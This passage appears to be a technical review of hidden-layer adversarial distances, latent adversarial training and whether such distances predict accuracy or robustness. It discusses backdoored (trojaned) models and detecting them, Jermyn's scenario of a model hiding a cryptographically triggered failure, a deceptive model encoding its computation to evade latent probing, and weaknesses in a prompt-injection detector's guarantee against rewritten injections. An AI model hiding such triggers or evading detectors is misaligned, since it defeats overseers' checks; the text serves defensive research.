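For LAFEAT, the most useful block in most networks was the second-to-last, whereas the Latent Attack worked best at the first or second layer. This may be because LAFEAT can benefit from a late layer without finding an image that reproduces particular activations there.

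### What a failed search can establish

A search that finds no matching input may have missed one. The front part is nonlinear, so the search can stop at an input that no small adjustment improves, even though a much better match exists elsewhere. It can also stall where the ReLU switches units off, because the gradient through those units is zero.

A search can fail to find an input that exists. On the network with manifold regularization, PGD failed to cause an error on 77.68% of the test images, but LAFEAT found changes within the same limit that caused errors on nearly all of them. Salvatore and colleagues treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger, undiscovered attack may exist. Similarly, the share of perturbations for which a search finds no matching input is only an upper bound on the share that no input can produce.

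The experimenter can test the search on targets that are known to be reachable. To do this, they alter x within the permitted limits, record the resulting activations, and check whether a new search from x can match them. These targets should be about as far from h as the perturbed activations are. If the search matches 95% of the known targets but only 3% of the perturbed activations, most of the perturbed activations are probably unreachable. If it matches only 10% of the known targets, its failure to match a perturbed activation is only weak evidence that the activation is unreachable.

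In some cases, it is possible to prove whether any input could produce the perturbation. Before the first ReLU, the activations are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so finding the closest match is a least-squares problem with a limit on each pixel, and standard software can find the best possible answer. After the first ReLU, linear programming can decide whether an exact match exists. The value before the ReLU must equal the target activation where the target is positive, and must be zero or below where the target is zero.

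Deeper layers rarely allow such a clear answer. A target with negative values after a ReLU is certainly unreachable. So is any target farther from h than a permitted input change could move the activations, but this distance test rules out only large perturbations, and the smallest ones are the most worrying. A report should therefore give separate figures for perturbations where the search found an input that flips the class, those where it found none, and those that are provably unreachable.

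### Learning from activations that inputs cannot reach

Ren and colleagues think the main advantage of perturbing hidden layers is that it can produce activations that no input could produce. In their view, changing the input changes activations only in limited ways, so studying inputs alone misses much of what a network has learned. They run the network many times with random Gaussian noise added to the activations at every layer, keeping the input and weights fixed, and count how often it predicts each class.

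Their best evidence comes from image classifiers with backdoors, or trojans, which predict a chosen target class when an image contains a trigger. As the noise grows, so does its effect on the logits, while the image's effect stays within a fixed limit, so with enough noise the predictions no longer depend on the image. At that point, ordinary networks spread their predictions over several classes, while networks with backdoors predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs. The pattern held for five ways of planting a backdoor and three network designs, though it was weaker in vision transformers.

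Heavy noise on the input also made the predictions independent of the image, but it did not single out the target class. Activations with that much noise at every layer are very unlikely to be produced by any input, yet they indicated a failure that a real input, an image with the trigger, can cause. However, the comparison is with random input noise, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised input search can also reveal the target class. Their method does not find the trigger or the smallest perturbation.

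An experiment with less noise supports their view more strongly. They removed all images of one class from CIFAR-10, gave its label to half the images of another class, and trained networks on the result, so nothing in the images distinguished the two classes. As the activation noise increased, the networks assigned more images from the second class to the first. Noise in the input or the weights had no consistent effect.

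They also measured "escape noise", the smallest amount of noise that changes an image's class in at least half the runs. Average escape noise fell as they trained networks on more images with random labels, while input and weight noise showed no consistent pattern. But they added the same amount of noise to every activation regardless of its scale, so differences in activation scale may explain part of the fall. In another test, escape noise was higher for typical images than for unusual ones. Input noise gave similar results, so allowing activations that no input could produce added little in that test.

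### Failures whose triggers nobody knows

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) gives a different reason to perturb activations even when a search finds no input that produces the perturbation. Jermyn considers a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Testers cannot produce such an input without solving the problem. But the model must contain an internal switch that the solution would flip, and an adversary who can change the activations only has to find that switch. A valid solution would produce the flipped state, yet a search for a matching input would almost certainly fail. Training the model to behave well with the switch flipped could remove the failure without anyone finding the input that triggers it.

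Much of this training may protect against states that no input can produce. In the opening example, it would train the back part to ignore h₁ − h₂, which is zero for every input. The training could also make the model worse at its ordinary task, as happened on one of Kumari and colleagues' five datasets.

Jermyn recognises part of this problem. An unrestricted adversary could make a language model output a forbidden word just by pushing the final layer's activations toward it, and training against that would achieve nothing. He therefore suggests that the adversary should leave the last few layers alone, change only a small share of a layer's activations, perhaps 10%, and make no extreme changes. If the adversary still succeeds every time, these limits are too loose.

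These limits reduce the drawbacks of the training but still allow states that no input can produce. If the opening example's two units belonged to an early layer of 1,000 units, the harmful perturbation would change 0.2% of the activations by 0.1 each, which all three limits allow.

The best reply to the objection is that, in a large model, nobody can reliably tell a state that no input can produce from one whose trigger is unknown. In the cryptographic example, no practical search can distinguish the two. The disagreement is then over whether protection against unknown failures is worth the loss in ordinary performance. Developers can measure that loss directly, but they can estimate the benefit only by testing the model on failures left out of training.

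When we measure a model, a small hidden-layer distance may reveal a switch like Jermyn's, or it may be harmless, as in the opening example. A large distance does not prove that the model is safe either. Jermyn warns that a deceptive model might encode its calculations so that no small, simple change to its activations would expose the bad behaviour. One reader of his post asked whether this kind of training might encourage such encoding. Another thought it generally would not, because the model would need information about its own activations and a way to control them.

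### A detector whose attackers control only text

The prompt-injection detector in *Beyond Over-Refusal* has an exact hidden-layer distance, but this "latent robustness radius" assumes an adversary who adds a vector directly to the activations. The attackers the detector is meant to stop cannot do this. They control only the text they plant, and have no access to the model's weights, its system prompt or the user's question.

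An experimenter could relate this radius to text by replacing words in a harmless text and measuring how far one layer's activations move. An edit that moves them by less than the radius cannot raise a false alarm at that layer. A larger move may raise one, depending on its direction, and replacing a single word could be enough to exceed the radius. The paper reports no measured radii, so readers cannot tell from it how many edits the guarantee covers.

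The detector combines several layers, which complicates the calculation. In one version, each layer votes and the detector raises an alarm when at least Γ layers vote for one. The paper gives the combined radius as the Γ-th smallest of the layers' radii and calls this exact, but its proof establishes only a lower bound. For example, if two layers have radii of 3 and 4 and both must vote for an alarm, the formula gives 4. But if the layers measure perpendicular directions, a single vector has to extend 3 in one direction and 4 in the other, so its length must be at least 5.

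The calculation also adds the same vector separately at every layer. A real change to the activations at one layer would usually reach the next layer as a different vector. The detector's default version adds up the layers' standardised scores instead of counting votes, so the published radius does not apply to it.

The paper's tests with injected text are better evidence about the attackers it describes. With the Qwen3-4B model, the detector missed at most 0.21% of injections for each of eight attack types and falsely flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. (The 2.9% comes from the paper's results table; its discussion gives 0.29%.) The attacks used their standard settings, so these results do not show how the detector would perform against someone who repeatedly rewrites an injection to lower its score. Such a search would be the text equivalent of the matching test for images.

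### When the attacker can change the activations directly

In split computing, an attacker who controls the connection between device and server can change the activations directly, without finding an input that produces them, so the unrestricted hidden-layer distance is the relevant one. In the opening example, such an attacker can make the classes tie with a change of length 0.14, even though no input would make the device send those activations. Limiting the search to activations that inputs can produce would make this system look completely safe.

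The server could still use reachability to detect tampering. In the example, it only has to check that h₁ and h₂ are equal, because every change that flips the class makes them differ. A real server would have to search for a matching input for each message, which would be slow, and it could reject genuine activations if the search failed. Faster statistical checks may miss the most dangerous changes, as the outlier detector in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did.

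## Testing whether larger distances go with better models

A better model can be more accurate on unseen data or more robust to altered inputs, and these don't reliably go together. Mouton cites a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers in which the more accurate ones were easier to attack, and another of eight in which they were harder to attack. A distance that predicts accuracy may therefore not predict robustness, so the two uses need separate tests.

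### Predicting the gap between training and test accuracy

Jiang and colleagues tested the link between distance and accuracy in 756 networks: 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. They varied settings such as width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), normalisation and data augmentation. They measured each network's generalisation gap, which is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. The gap ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points for the convolutional networks, from 6 to 13.5 for the CIFAR-10 ResNets and from 1 to 75 for the CIFAR-100 ResNets.

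For each network, they calculated Taylor estimates, scaled by total variance, at the input and three hidden layers. Their five summary statistics per layer gave 20 numbers, s₁ to s₂₀, for a linear regression:

predicted gap = b + a₁ log s₁ + a₂ log s₂ + … + a₂₀ log s₂₀.

They fitted the coefficients on 90% of the networks in a group, predicted the gaps of the other 10%, and averaged the results over ten such splits. An R² of 0 means no better than always guessing the average gap, and a negative value means worse than that. The results for the held-out networks were:

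| Distances used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| First hidden layer only | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Second hidden layer only | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Third hidden layer only | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All four, without scaling | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| All four, without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

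The third hidden layer was the best single layer for both CIFAR-10 groups and the worst for CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets, no single layer gave an R² above 0.33, but all four together gave 0.81. Much of the information in that group therefore comes from combining the distances at different layers, and measuring only one layer would miss it.

These results are strong, but they give little evidence about networks with unfamiliar settings. Jiang and colleagues trained each configuration two or three times, and they do not mention keeping the repeats together when they split the networks. With a random split, about 90% of the held-out convolutional networks and nearly all the held-out ResNets would have the same settings as at least one network used to fit the regression.

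They also combined the groups and fitted a new regression to each combination. R² was 0.88 for the two designs combined on CIFAR-10, 0.95 for ResNets on both datasets and 0.93 for all the networks together. These figures therefore do not show that a formula fitted to one design or dataset works on another.

A high R² also does not mean that larger distances go with smaller gaps. If they always did, every coefficient in the regression would be negative, but 12 of the 20 coefficients for the convolutional networks were positive. At the second hidden layer, for example, a larger median predicted a larger gap, while a larger third quartile predicted a smaller one. Individual coefficients are unreliable because the five statistics for a layer tend to rise and fall together. Adding up a layer's coefficients avoids this problem, because the sum gives the effect of multiplying all that layer's distances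 by the same factor. The sum was negative for the input and the last two hidden layers, but slightly positive for the first hidden layer. The regression shows that the distances help predict the gap, but the simpler claim that a larger distance means a better network needs a separate test.

### Ranking 550 networks by their average distance

Mouton ran that test on the PGDL benchmark. Each of its eight groups contains networks trained on one dataset with different settings. The benchmark's organisers trained every network to at least 99% accuracy on its training data, so the networks in a group differ in accuracy almost only on the test data.

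He first repeated the regression within each group, holding out a third of the networks. The smallest group had only 21 networks for fitting. With 20 distance statistics, its average R² was about −2,200, because a regression with nearly as many coefficients as examples can fit those examples almost perfectly and still predict badly. He then cut the statistics to two per layer. With hidden layers only, R² was above 0.9 for three groups, between 0.63 and 0.72 for three more, and 0.38 and 0.30 for the other two. These figures may be slightly too high because he made the cut after seeing the larger regression fail.

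A regression needs a set of similar networks whose test accuracy is already known. To test the distance without a regression, Mouton ranked the networks in each group by their average Taylor estimate of the distance and compared this ranking with test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two. A value of 0.5 means that the network with the larger distance was also more accurate in 75% of pairs.

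| Group | Networks | Test accuracy (%) | Input | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Average of all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 66.8–86.3 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54 | 70.3–95.1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 96 | 53.9–67.9 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 64 | 25.3–66.7 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
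| Flowers | 96 | 58.4–73.9 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Pets | 48 | 44.8–51.8 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90.4–93.6 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84.4–93.1 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

(The hidden layers here are convolutional layers. CINIC-10 is a dataset of small images similar to CIFAR-10.)

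On average, hidden-layer distances predicted better than input distances, but the best layer varied by group. On the first CIFAR-10 group, the last layer gave 0.83 and the first 0.58. On CINIC-10 with batch normalisation, the first layer gave 0.80 and the last only 0.11. The first layer had the highest average, but Mouton could see this only after testing every option on all eight groups, so someone with a new set of networks would not know which layer to use.

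Rank correlation can also be misleading if one setting changes both the distance and the accuracy. Suppose deeper networks have larger distances and are more accurate for some unrelated reason. Distance will then correlate with accuracy across a mixture of shallow and deep networks, even if it doesn't predict accuracy among networks of the same depth.

Mouton therefore also used the benchmark's official score, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how much information the distances give about which network has the smaller gap, comparing only networks that share the same values of two settings. The final score is the lowest result across all pairs of settings. Distances at the input scored 4.4 on average, and those at the first hidden layer scored 16.7. For the house-number networks, whose rank correlations at the input and the first hidden layer were nearly equal, the scores were 6.1 and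 37.1. Much of the rank correlation at the input in that group may therefore come from the settings. The score controls for only two settings at a time, so even a high value doesn't prove that larger distances cause better accuracy.

### Where hidden-layer distances fail

To find out which settings cause the failures, Mouton calculated the rank correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, using the first hidden layer. When only weight decay varied, the correlation was perfect in the Flowers and augmented CIFAR-10 groups but 0 for Fashion-MNIST. When only depth varied, it was 0.96 in the first CIFAR-10 group and −0.50 for Fashion-MNIST. When only dropout (randomly switching off units during training) varied, it was 0.96 for the house numbers and −0.53 for Flowers. No setting consistently caused the failures, and he concluded that success depends more on the dataset and the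 type of network.

The Pets and Fashion-MNIST groups also have the narrowest ranges of test accuracy, seven and about three percentage points. Networks with similar accuracy are harder to rank, and Mouton thinks this explains the poor results on these two groups. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation for Fashion-MNIST, because a different distance, described below, reached a correlation of 0.60 on the same networks.

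Inaccurate Taylor estimates are another possible cause. Mouton tested this by remeasuring the distances with his version of DeepFool, using 5,000 training images per network, or all of them in the two smaller datasets. At the first hidden layer, the average rank correlation was 0.51 with Taylor estimates, 0.53 with DeepFool using full steps, and 0.52 with the more accurate quarter steps. The average official scores were 16.8, 16.7 and 16.1, respectively. At the input, the average correlation was 0.26 with full steps and 0.19 with quarter steps.

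More accurate distances therefore made almost no difference to the predictions at the hidden layer. The Taylor estimate is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to rank networks by expected accuracy, since the hidden-layer searches took days. The result does not apply to uses that depend on the size of the distance.

### Searching only the directions in which images vary

According to Mouton, input distances fail because the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that hardly matters for classifying new images. For example, the border pixels of the MNIST digits are black in every training image. A network may be very sensitive to those pixels without making mistakes on ordinary digits.

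His alternative, the constrained margin, comes from the restricted search described earlier, which uses only the three to eight input directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions, p₁ to p_m, and the search considers only points of the form

x + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + β_m p_m.

A standard rule sets the number of directions for each dataset at the point where adding more stops explaining much more variance. This table gives the rank correlations with test accuracy when DeepFool measures all the distances:

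| Group | Input distance | First hidden layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| SVHN | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flowers | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Pets | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
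| Average | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

The constrained margin beat the hidden-layer distance in six of the eight groups, and its average official score was 28.1, compared with 16.7 for the hidden layer. If anything, the comparison favours the hidden layer, because Mouton used the layer and DeepFool step size that had already given the best overall scores on these networks. He developed the constrained margin using only the first four groups in the table. On the other four, it averaged 27.2, compared with 24.2 for the best published alternative he compared it with.

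Estimating the distance accurately matters more for the constrained margin than for the ordinary distances. With Taylor estimates, the constrained margin's average score was 17.6, barely above the hidden layer's 16.8.

Further tests support the idea that the choice of directions matters, not just their number. On the first CIFAR-10 group and the Flowers group, Mouton measured distances within sets of ten directions, starting with those in which the images vary most. The rank correlation fell sharply as he moved to directions with less variation. It also fell as he added more directions to the first ten, until it matched that of the ordinary input distance.

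He also broke down the ordinary input perturbations of 12 networks by direction. The directions that account for 70% of the variation in the images made up about 1% or less of the perturbation. The directions that account for the last 1% of the variation generally made up 40% to 80%. The nearest boundary was therefore mostly in directions along which the images hardly differ.

The method can fail when the directions with the most variation have little to do with the classes. Suppose the classes differ by 2 in one feature, while the other features vary by about 10 for unrelated reasons. The search would move along those other features, and the measured distance would be very large no matter how well the network separated the classes. The constrained margin also did badly on the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalisation, and Mouton does not know why.

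A good predictor of accuracy can still be a poor measure of robustness. Suppose a network's logit gap is 3 and falls at a rate of 1 along a direction in which images vary and 6 along one in which they hardly vary. Its constrained margin, measured along the first direction, is 3, but its input distance is 3/√37 ≈ 0.49. A second network with the same gap and rates of 1 and 0.5 has the same constrained margin, but its input distance is 2.68. An attacker who can change the image in any direction therefore needs a change more than five times as large for the second network.

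### Training networks to have large distances

One way to study robustness is to increase the distances during training and observe the effect. Elsayed and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for training examples whose Taylor estimate fell below a chosen minimum. They applied the penalty at the input, at the hidden and output layers, or at all of these.

According to Mouton's summary, the networks were more robust to adversarial examples than networks with standard training, and more accurate when some of the training labels were wrong. With ordinary labels, the average distance increased but test accuracy did not improve significantly. The benefit with wrong labels fits Mouton's own finding that mislabelled training images also reduce the input distances of the correctly labelled ones. A penalty on small distances may counteract this reduction.

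The experiment is weak evidence that the hidden-layer distances themselves made the networks robust. The version that penalised small distances at every layer also did so at the input, where distance directly measures robustness. Mouton also notes that Elsayed and colleagues did not scale the distances, so larger activations could explain some of the increase.

A quantity can be useful in training without being useful for comparing finished networks. Jiang and colleagues calculated Elsayed and colleagues' penalty for their own networks, at the same four layers where they measured distances, and used it to predict the generalisation gap. R² on held-out networks was negative for all three groups. That test was about accuracy, but a quantity that is useful in training could also fail to predict robustness.

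### Latent adversarial training against unseen failures

Latent adversarial training limits the size of the hidden-layer perturbation instead of penalising short distances. It chooses the weights of F and B, the front and back parts, that minimise

the sum over training examples of max loss(B(F(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct class, and the maximum is over the permitted changes δ. Kumari and colleagues had used a version of this to improve robustness to standard input attacks. Casper and colleagues tested whether it helps against failures that were absent from training.

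The researchers first planted trojans in each model by training it on altered data. They then trained it further on clean data in one of three ways: with worst-case changes to the input, with worst-case changes to a hidden layer, or with random changes to the hidden layer. For text, they made the input changes to the embeddings. To keep activations realistic, they limited each altered activation to the range found in the current batch of examples. Afterwards, they measured performance on clean data, under new kinds of attack, and on inputs that set off the trojans.

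The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It had eight trojans, four triggered by a small patch in the image and four by a natural feature that appears in some photographs. The new attacks were 18 methods not used in training.

Making a model more robust often lowers its clean accuracy, so Casper and colleagues trained each model with several values of ε and plotted each saved version by its clean accuracy and robustness. They then drew a frontier through the versions that no other version beat on both measures. A larger area under the frontier means that better combinations of the two are available.

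Every point on the image classifier's frontiers came from latent adversarial training. It improved the area by 68% more than training on altered inputs did for both the new attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. Most of the models trained on altered inputs became more vulnerable to the new attacks than they were before that training.

The gains were much smaller for a text classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. Its eight trojans were mislabelled examples, each repeated 250 times in the training data, and the new attacks were texts that people had written to fool such a classifier. The advantage over altered embeddings was 1.1% for the attacks and 1.0% for the trojans. Latent adversarial training did best where clean performance and robustness were fairly balanced, but it did not always outperform the other methods.

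In experiments with a language model that generates text, training on either altered embeddings or altered hidden activations made the model more likely to show its trojan behaviour in some configurations, even though none of this training included the trigger.

These comparisons may overstate the benefit of perturbing hidden layers. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that gave good clean and robust performance. For the text classifier, this was layer 3 of 24. A developer who chose a layer without testing it against unseen failures might get worse results. The frontiers for latent adversarial training also combine runs under two different measures of perturbation size. Unless the other methods had as many runs, latent adversarial training had more chances to produce a good result.

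### From successful training to a useful measurement

Even if training on hidden-layer perturbations always made models more robust, the hidden-layer distance might not predict robustness. Casper and colleagues measured three outcomes, but not the hidden-layer distance. Their training presumably increased that distance at the chosen layer, but it could also have improved robustness in other ways. For example, it changes the front part of the network, which may come to shrink harmful input changes, as Kumari and colleagues' sensitivity estimates suggested for training on altered inputs. The hidden-layer distance would not capture that improvement.

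Comparing networks from different training methods can also create a correlation that is useless for choosing between similar networks. Here are six invented networks:

| Training | Hidden-layer distance | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0 | 5 |
| Standard | 1.2 | 4 |
| Standard | 1.4 | 3 |
| Latent adversarial | 2.0 | 50 |
| Latent adversarial | 2.2 | 49 |
| Latent adversarial | 2.4 | 48 |

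Across all six networks, the linear correlation between distance and accuracy under attack is 0.94. But within each training method, the network with the larger distance is always less robust. The distance therefore only identifies each network's training method, which the developer already knew.

### How closely hidden-layer and input distances can agree

Mouton measured both the hidden-layer distance and the input distance for the same 550 networks, so his results show more directly how hidden-layer distance relates to robustness. Each distance's rank correlation with test accuracy limits how strongly the two distances can correlate with each other.

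In the Flowers group, the hidden-layer distance ordered 74% of pairs of networks the same way as test accuracy, and the input distance ordered 38% that way. The two distances agree on a pair if both match the accuracy order or both contradict it. Both can match it for at most 38% of pairs and both can contradict it for at most 26%, so they agree on at most 64% of pairs. Their rank correlation is therefore at most 0.28.

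If the two distances have rank correlations a and b with accuracy, the correlation between the distances must lie between |a + b| − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For the DeepFool results in the table above, the maximum is 0.19 for the first CIFAR-10 group, 0.28 for Flowers and 0.36 for augmented CIFAR-10. The minimum is 0.35 for the house numbers and 0.44 for CINIC-10 with batch normalisation. For the other three groups, the range is too wide to be informative.

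The first hidden layer's distance was a poor guide to the input distance in at least three of the eight groups, and a moderate or better guide in two. This is striking because the layer is so close to the input. However, the comparison uses average distances over training images, and a different layer or scaling method might give closer agreement. The benchmark varies ordinary training settings, so it gives no evidence about networks trained to resist attacks.

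### A study that would test the link directly

A direct test requires a large set of networks with a wide range of robustness, including several from each training method. RobustBench would be a practical starting point because it already lists many networks' accuracy under AutoAttack. Researchers could measure the hidden-layer distances of the networks whose weights are available. They would also need to train groups of networks that differ only in one setting or the random seed, since the networks on RobustBench differ in many ways.

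For each network, the researchers would measure the smallest perturbation at the input and at several hidden layers, using the same test images and finding it by search rather than by the Taylor estimate. They should scale the hidden-layer distances in at least two ways. They should also record how far input attacks of a fixed size move the activations at each layer, to measure the contribution of the front part of the network.

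Researchers should choose the layer, scaling method and summary statistic using one set of networks and test them on another, keeping all repeats of a configuration in the same set. Holding out all networks trained with one method would be a harder test of whether the relationship holds for new kinds of network.

The main result would be the rank correlation between hidden-layer distance and input robustness, calculated separately for each training method. If the two are unrelated, 95% of samples of ten networks will have correlations between about −0.49 and 0.49. The range narrows to about ±0.32 with 20 networks and ±0.19 with 50. Repeated runs of one configuration provide less evidence than the same number of independent networks.

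The hidden-layer distance should also be compared with simpler predictors, such as clean accuracy and the average logit gap. If it predicts robustness no better than the logit gap does, the search is not worth the computation. If the purpose is to anticipate unknown failures, the outcome to predict should be the success rates of attacks and trojans that were not used in training, as in Casper and colleagues' experiments. A distance that predicts resistance to small pixel changes well could still fail to predict those rates.
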